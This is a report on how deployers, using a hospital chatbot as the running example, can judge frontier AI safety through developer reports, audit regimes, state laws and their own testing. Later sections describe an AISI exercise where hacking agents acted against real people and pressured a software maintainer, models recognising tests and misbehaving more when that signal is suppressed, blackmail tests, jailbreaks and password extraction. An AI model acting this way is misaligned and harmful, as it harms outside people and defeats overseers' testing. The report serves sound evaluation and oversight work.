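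Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. Abu Dhabi's G42 scored 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so 34% isn't a failing mark in the ordinary sense. It is more useful to compare these scores with the result for a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion, which would be just over 50%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices their competitors already use.

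All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company can hardly break a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if its framework doesn't define the word. But the ratings only measure what the documents contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could do more in private than it writes down, or write down a lot and ignore it.

The December rating of Anthropic, the top-rated company, is also out of date because it covers the company's policy from before it dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a panel of seven experts evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks but did their own grading. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek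 and Mistral, which have published no framework, each got an F. Comparing these grades with the percentages can't show a trend, since the graders and the scale were different. The institute adds that SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

### Reports that came late or never

Developers may also publish a report only after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and Reed and colleagues date the report they examined to 27 June, three months after the first release. British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments to publish. Members of the public were already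 using the model, so Google's explanation is weaker than it would be for a trial with a few selected testers.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was less intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, since a weaker model probably adds little to the danger from a stronger one already on sale. But the argument doesn't help a business that wants to know how GPT-4.1 responds to a suicidal customer, because a less capable model can easily respond worse.

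xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a model card, although the company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on the social network X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the release. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version that same August. Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded the ones in the draft.

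In the meantime, users did their own testing. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. A few days later, xAI confirmed the behaviour and changed the model's instructions. It explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for what its makers thought. An anonymous user of the forum LessWrong reported that it took very little effort to get instructions for making nerve agents from the model. Nobody seems to have established publicly whether those instructions would have worked, so the report is better evidence about the model's refusals than about its knowledge of chemistry. Both discoveries came within days of release, when businesses could already buy access to the model.

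### What the law now requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to write technical documentation, which for the most powerful models includes the results of safety evaluations. This documentation goes to the EU's AI Office on request, not to the public. Businesses that build a model into their own products receive different documents, which must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The Act's list of minimum contents for these documents covers items such as intended tasks, permitted uses, file formats and licence terms, but does not include safety test results. A European hospital that built its own chatbot could receive everything on the list and still not know how the model performed in safety tests. The developer may also withhold trade secrets.

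Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most powerful models. They need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can,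 and keep the full text for five years. Readers should be able to tell whether a missing passage concerned a weapon or a business secret, which is often unclear in voluntary reports.

Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the same researchers consider less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Customers who know the Responsible Scaling Policy may not realise that Anthropic wrote a shorter document to comply with the law.

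New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger the public.

SB 53 would probably have prevented a delay like Google's, because developers must publish the summary no later than the release. It might not have applied to GPT-4.1. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer could no longer avoid it by saying that a model was not at the frontier. But Wan and colleagues found that training compute is one of the subjects companies are most secretive about, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether the law applies. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more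 than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a chatbot does by giving one patient the wrong dose.

### Omissions and dangerous details

Even a developer that published everything on the list of six could mislead its readers by choosing which results to report. If a model fails a safety test half the time, a developer that ran the test five times and published only the best run could report a pass about 97% of the time, and every detail of that run could be accurate. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Doctors could not have found the missing data by reading the published studies carefully.

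Medicine partly addressed this problem by requiring researchers to register trials before running them, so that others would notice missing results. An AI developer could similarly publish its planned tests before training ends, along with the results that would delay a release. The STREAM criteria move in this direction by including whether a developer set its thresholds before or after the test. Registration would make it harder to drop a bad result quietly, but it wouldn't reveal unregistered tests or false numbers. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The other ratings that rely on public documents have the same weakness.

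The danger of printing certain details is easier to deal with, because most of the six items are harmless. Publishing the number of trials or a human expert's score doesn't help anyone make a toxin. An example question can be riskier, but McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could black out the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure while still letting readers see how hard the question is. If even that would reveal too much, they suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The hospital would then have to trust the institute's statement for that part of the evidence, and would need to know how much the developer had shown the institute.

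## The case for auditors with private access

An independent auditor could examine a developer's private evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion, much as McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government institute could do with a dangerous test question. Brundage and colleagues made a detailed case for this in January 2026. They don't think outsiders should have to take the developer's word for evidence that must stay confidential, and they point out that much of it takes an expert to interpret. Shareholders similarly can't go through a company's bank records, so an accountant does it for them and signs a statement they can rely on.

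The paper has more than 40 authors. Several work for organisations that assess AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR, so they would probably benefit if developers had to submit to more audits. They also know from experience how little most outsiders get to see.

### What an audit would examine

The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A general-purpose model counts as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best, and the paper focuses on developers that keep their models' weights private. Very little existing work met this definition at the end of 2025, because most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer.

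An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The hospital should care a good deal about this last category, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen:

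- The auditor examines the main product while an unreleased model, or a version built for one customer, is more dangerous.
- The developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, without changing the model itself.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses to plan an attack may still help if a program splits the plan into harmless-looking requests.
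- The developer protects its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief runs the model without any filters.

The auditor would therefore study the developer's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a developer that can't explain what a large share of its chips did last year may have trained a model that the auditor hasn't seen. The auditor would study management because someone has to act on the test results. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss internal warnings, as The New York Times reported, no test of a finished model would have revealed it.

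### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell which kind an audit is. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Could it detect deliberate deception? | Feasible? |
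|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | No | Yes, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most of it | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nearly all of it | Perhaps late 2027 |

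Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor can query several versions of the model, switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and read the model's chain of thought and a few internal documents. The auditor would ask its own unpublished biology questions and have specialists try to draw out more. It would trust the developer about nearly everything else, including whether the tested version is the one on sale. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence of serious help. That is better evidence than the developer's word alone, because the auditor chose the questions. But the model could still pass by concealing its abilities, or because the developer lied about which model it had supplied. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, and count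 METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

An AAL-2 auditor can remove every safeguard, interview staff, and read records of decisions and samples of the training and testing logs. It would repeat some of the developer's biological tests to see whether it got the same results. If the developer had run a test five times and published only the best run, the auditor could find the other four in the logs. It would look inside the model for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and use a statistical fingerprint to check that customers were getting the same model. It could then report that the developer had described its tests accurately and followed its own rules for release. It would still assume that the logs were genuine and its samples typical, so a developer that secretly trained another model on virology data could probably fool it.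 The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and can examine any system, decision or employee, as well as the weights and training data. It also checks what the developer's computing power was used for. For example, if the developer's chips could have done 100 units of work last year and the auditor can account for 97, any hidden training run used at most three. The auditor could then extend the finding about biological weapons from one model to every model above a certain size. That broader finding would still depend on the monitoring equipment working properly and on at least one of the auditors involved being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high.

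AAL-4 auditors assume that the developer is trying to cheat, as arms inspectors might. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced visits, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. They could detect even a fairly small secret project to train a model on weapons biology, unless the developer evaded them in a way nobody had thought of. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and it goes well beyond what a hospital needs. The paper describes it as infeasible today.

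The levels measure how hard it would be to mislead the auditor, not how well anyone can test for biological danger. Anthropic's long laboratory trial produced ambiguous results even though the company supported it. An AAL-4 auditor who had watched the whole trial could be certain that it was run honestly and still not know how to interpret the results.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Companies negotiating a merger face the same problem, and often let a small team that takes no part in business decisions read the sensitive files in a controlled room. AI auditors could work the same way, or divide the most sensitive material among several people. Software called PySyft lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute,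 but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

### Government institutes

Governments already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed, and some developers have given them access to chains of thought and internal documents. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists work with both institutes among the existing foundations for American regulation.

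A government institute is well suited to checking the claim about biological weapons, since officials can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge that no private evaluator should have. Because that knowledge is classified, the institute may not be able to publish much. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the scheme President Trump ordered in June, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (officials had earlier considered 90). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of cyber capability. An agency could therefore learn something alarming about a model without the hospital hearing of it.

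The scheme also gives the government no power to license models or block a release. Mondaq suggests that refusing to take part could damage a developer's reputation enough to make the scheme nearly compulsory in practice.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors working under public rules, roughly as in financial auditing. They don't want governments to do most of the auditing because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and because they would rather not concentrate so much power over AI in one institution.

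### Certificates and cloud providers

The certificates in the hospital's papers, commonly SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, are based on real inspections, but those inspections seldom cover the model's behaviour.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a company protects the data and systems it runs for customers. It always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. A Type 1 report covers the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The hospital had only OpenAI's word that encryption and access controls protect the stored model. A SOC 2 report could help, because an accountant who tested those controls might find that the statement was false. The hospital would need to check which systems the report covered, because a report on customers' data may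 not extend to the model's weights.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks that the company has a policy, makes named people responsible, assesses risks and corrects problems. These requirements are sensible, but they leave the company to decide how much risk to accept.

Two developers could test their models for dangerous biological advice in the same way, and each could send the results to its own committee, keep minutes and review the process every year. One committee might approve a model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 attempts, while the other approves a model that does so once in 100. Both companies could earn the certificate, because both have a process and follow it. The hospital would know that a committee had met, but not what rate of dangerous advice it had accepted.

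The cloud provider can tell the hospital which version of a model it runs, which filters it has added and who can reach its servers. This could be valuable alongside an audit, because the provider could confirm that the hospital was buying the version the auditor had examined. But running a model doesn't show the provider how the developer trained or tested it, and the provider earns money each time the hospital uses the model. If the provider's product page only repeats the developer's safety claims, it gives the hospital no additional evidence.

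### Who would check the auditors

Auditors can fail too. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, which both collapsed in scandals their auditors had failed to prevent. They also write that the public has long expected a financial audit to guarantee against fraud, while auditors offer a more modest assurance. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding, especially if a developer advertised an AAL-1 audit simply as "independently audited".

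One proposed remedy is accreditation. Auditors would earn a basic qualification covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Governments could then require accredited auditors for the models they buy.

They also want a body that inspects the auditors' work, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. An AI version would set standards and could fine auditors or take away their credentials. It might ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusions matched. To make it harder for the AI or auditing industry to capture this body, they would give many board seats to people from outside both. Letting several governments appoint and remove members would reduce the risk that any one government took control. How developers choose and pay their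 auditors would also affect the quality of the audits.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers with industry funding and government supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

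Hassabis's body would mostly test models, with outside auditors helping, so it would do less to check auditors than the comparison to a financial regulator might suggest. FINRA supervises brokers directly, and it is the PCAOB that supervises the accountants who check companies. Developers, including Hassabis's own company, would probably provide most of the body's money and advise on its first tests, although he wants it eventually to write private tests that they can't see.

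According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have his body running before the end of 2026. Three days after his essay was published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* suggests the plan soon ran into trouble. The accord that Trump and the six executives signed in September relies on outside auditors and assigns no agency to supervise them.

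### What the audit laws require

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York require no such audit, and that the Illinois law has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

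The auditor has a narrow task despite those powers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. For the claim about biological weapons, the auditor could check whether the developer had assessed the risk as it had promised in its safety framework and had published a summary. If the framework set a low standard, the developer might comply fully and still sell a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies, and contain few standards of their own that an auditor could apply.

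Checking a developer against its own promises is still useful. Outsiders can currently read Anthropic's policy but can't tell whether the company follows it. The Illinois law also makes it harder for a developer to change its framework quietly, because it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so a hospital that believed a developer had broken it couldn't sue under it.

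California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how it will recognise "independent verification organisations" and when it will withdraw that recognition. The agency must consider the organisations' expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. The organisations may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Senator McNerney's office presented the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence". Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in the state, and recognising auditors doesn't mean California endorses any model.

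AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits AB 1405 covers. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

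Other governments are still considering what to do. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

### Cost, expertise and findings that expire

Audits are expensive for a hospital but probably not for a leading developer. A $1 million audit would be about one thirty-thousandth of the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. If 1,000 deployers relied on that audit, it would cost $1,000 per deployer, much less than any of them would pay to investigate the developer alone. The cost is more of a problem if only some developers pay it, because careful companies then have an expense that careless ones avoid. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to take part, and the Illinois law could help by making large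 developers bear the cost together.

Money won't quickly produce enough auditors, because the work requires several kinds of expertise. An audit of the biological weapons claim needs people who understand dangerous pathogens, AI testing and computer security, preferably without shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part and take responsibility for the whole. They also hope to train academics, including graduate students. They would give honest auditors some legal protection, because a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models if a developer could sue it over an unwelcome finding.

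Companies will need auditors before these plans can have much effect. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before California must set out how it will recognise qualified auditors. Some companies may therefore hire auditors who are still learning the job, and outsiders will have little way of telling which companies have done so.

Findings about a model can also go out of date before anyone reads them. If a developer updates its model every six weeks and an audit takes three months, the model the auditor first examined will be two versions old when the report appears. Claims about biological weapons are especially likely to become outdated, since a new model may be more capable in biology than the last.

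Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state which model version and settings each finding covers, and want the finding to lapse when those change. Automatic monitoring could detect changes to the model and its filters, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Auditors could examine matters that change more slowly, such as security or who has the authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. The objection that audit findings go out of date is therefore stronger against audits of one model's answers than against audits of the company that makes it.

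From a lapsed finding, the hospital would at least know that its evidence was out of date, although its chatbot might already be running on the new version. Even a current audit of the developer wouldn't cover the hospital's own instructions, its library of leaflets or the filter it added. Brundage and colleagues expect organisations in high-risk settings to need separate checks on how they use a model, and the hospital can begin those without the developer's permission.

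## The case for testing the model's behaviour directly

A hospital that can send messages to a model can check how it answers instead of relying on the developer's account. Its staff can write to the chatbot as a worried parent would, read the reply and ask a pharmacist whether any dose it gives is right. On this view, a deployer should treat the developer's report as background and base its decision on what it has seen the model do. Researchers can test any model on sale in the same way and publish what they find.

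Direct testing can also catch faults that an audit of the developer would miss. The hospital tests the chatbot its patients will use, with its own instructions, leaflets and filter in place. Neumann and Singh's support chatbot went wrong only when several parts worked together, and a test of the whole system might reveal that kind of fault. The hospital also writes the questions, so the developer can't pick ones its model answers well. Hospitals have found problems this way before, for instance when they tested a sepsis prediction model on their own patients.

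### The steps of an acceptance test

Buyers of machinery often run an acceptance test before they pay, to see whether the machine does what the contract promises. The hospital could do the same with its chatbot:

1. List the harms that matter in this setting, and decide before testing how often each would be tolerable. They might include a wrong dose, a failure to send someone with chest pain to emergency care, encouragement of self-harm, and the release of another patient's details.
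2. Write realistic cases for each harm, ideally based on real messages with the names removed. Some should contain spelling mistakes or leave out something important, as patients' messages do.
3. Run each case many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a dangerous answer appears one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, but twenty runs will catch it about 88% of the time.
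4. Grade the answers against written rules, with clinicians checking at least a sample.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions, the leaflets or the filter change.

Some of the test cases need to be long conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. The models generally pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but could become encouraging after a few more messages. A hospital that tested only single questions would see the sensible first reply and miss the later encouragement.

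Testers often use another AI model to grade answers because reading thousands of them takes so long, but that model makes mistakes. OpenAI (2025) tested how well Anthropic's models resisted attempts to talk them out of refusals, and its automated grader scored Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of that gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained that they must apply to everyone equally.

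The grading rules can also be wrong. In another test, OpenAI instructed models to speak only in poems and then simulated an emergency. All of them dropped the verse and gave direct advice, as a hospital would want its chatbot to do, but this counted as a failure to follow instructions.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the hospital runs *n* independent trials and none goes wrong. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce one only 5% of the time:

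(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

That may not be low enough. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time would have about a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it then handled 100,000 conversations a month, it would fail in about 500 of them.

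The hospital would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out failure rates above 1 in 100,000. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per conversation, running them would cost only $6,000. But grading them would take a nurse 10,000 hours at two minutes each, which is more than five years of full-time work. The chatbot would also have to be much safer than the target to pass. If it failed once in 100,000 conversations, it would fail three times on average in a test this size. It would need a failure rate of about one in a million to have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing.

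An automated grader saves the nurse's time but weakens the result. If it catches only 80% of dangerous answers, 300 trials with nothing flagged rule out failure rates above 1.25%, not 1%. When a failure turns up, the hospital may rewrite its instructions and rerun the same cases until they all pass. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to that last run because the hospital has adjusted the chatbot to fit those cases, so it needs to test the chatbot on new ones.

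The hospital can learn more from its trials by concentrating on dangerous subjects. In the earlier example, 500 conversations a year touched on overdose or self-harm, so 30,000 of them would take 60 years of ordinary use. The hospital could generate that many in days of testing and, if none showed a failure, rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 for those subjects. The cases would have to be varied, though. If the model tends to treat the same case the same way, 30 cases run ten times each count as fewer than 300 independent trials. At worst they count as 30, and the hospital can rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

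### Patients and attackers

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of the messages the chatbot will receive. Testers can roughly achieve this for ordinary patients, but hostile users look for the wording that works. They learn from each refusal and can tell others when they succeed.

Even an attacker who learned nothing from earlier attempts could keep trying. If the model fails 1% of the time, a rate that 300 trials without a failure can barely rule out, that attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. Once someone posts a working prompt online, it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

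For attacks, it is more useful to measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The hospital could pay two specialists to attack the chatbot for a week and record what they achieved and how long it took. If they failed, an attacker of similar skill would probably also need more than a week. The hospital would still know little about how the chatbot would respond to more skilled attackers or to methods invented after the test.

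### What direct tests have found

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. They used the APIs available to outside programmers, although each company relaxed some of its filters for the other.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had a version of Claude play difficult users and invent the settings. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes gave detailed help with terrorist attacks, bombs and illegal drugs when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, and a plain request was usually enough. But the researchers reported that o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most of the tests, which makes the results more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor.

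OpenAI found that the two Claude models were good but not perfect at protecting a password hidden in their instructions. In one case, Opus 4 identified the user's request as a trick but still revealed the password. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. A hospital might prefer the refusals, although patients might stop using a chatbot that refused too often. When a tester asked how restaurant owners had hidden dirty kitchens from inspectors in the past, o4-mini gave detailed advice on forging the records.

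VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that the companies hoped such tests would help businesses choose a model, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how often anything will go wrong. Bowman and colleagues describe their tests of blackmail and similar conduct as "existence proofs", meaning they show that a model will do something in some situation. Most of those results came from 100 samples each, so a model that never blackmailed anyone in a given scenario could still do so up to about 3% of the time. Anthropic's software also suited Claude better than OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before either report came out, so buyers were reading about older models.

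The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more alarming result in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The runs used seven models as agents, which work through a task on their own using software tools. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

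Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine in 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs, which is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

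AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open access to the internet, a combination that customers can't buy. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs without this mistake. AISI concludes that the behaviour was possible but can't say how likely it is elsewhere. The incident also shows that testing can be dangerous. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system, but nobody had set up monitoring to stop an agent during the test. A hospital whose chatbot can book appointments or send emails should test a copy that has no connection to real patients.

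### Models that recognise a test

AISI could not establish whether its agents thought they were acting in a fictional exercise. This uncertainty affects direct testing in general, because a test is useful only if the model would behave similarly outside it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make a dangerous model look safe, or a safe one look dangerous if it misbehaves because it recognises that nothing is at stake.

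Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to classify them. They then calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

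These scores have some uncertainty because the choice of conversations can change the ranking. All the models in one experiment found conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.5 especially realistic, and Li and colleagues applied a correction for this. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not think about it unprompted, though models do sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the downloadable models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity.

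There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. A participant in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card describing an experiment in which researchers suppressed one of a model's internal signals for being in a test. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, though still less than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other signals had much smaller effects. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. A hospital can't repeat the experiment on a commercial model, because doing so requires access to the model's internal workings.

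Researchers disagree about how much this undermines testing. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, agrees that evaluators can learn little from a test about settings other than the one tested. But he sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

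Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for the hospital than for AISI, because a model that doesn't know the right dose of a medicine won't learn it by noticing a test. The risk is greater for claims about what a model will not do, such as deceiving users, because a model that notices a test may be able to choose to behave differently during it. The hospital can reduce the risk by testing with real messages, and by starting with a trial in which a nurse reads every reply before the patient does. Those conversations are real, so there is no test for the model to recognise.

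### Results that apply to another product

The hospital's results apply only to the system it tested. Cloud providers often let customers choose between a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the provider retires it, and a general name that always points to the latest version. A hospital that chose the general name could end up running a model it had never tested. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days.

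A small nightly test would catch large changes. If an update raised the failure rate on dangerous questions to 5%, sixty varied cases would produce at least one failure on the first night about 95% of the time. If the rate rose to only 0.1%, the hospital would need about fifty nights for the same chance of seeing a failure. Old cases are also better at finding old faults than new faults. One of OpenAI's tests in 2025 replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat particular models, and OpenAI warned that other models might have weaknesses the test didn't cover. A new version of the hospital's own model might also have weaknesses that the old cases don't cover.

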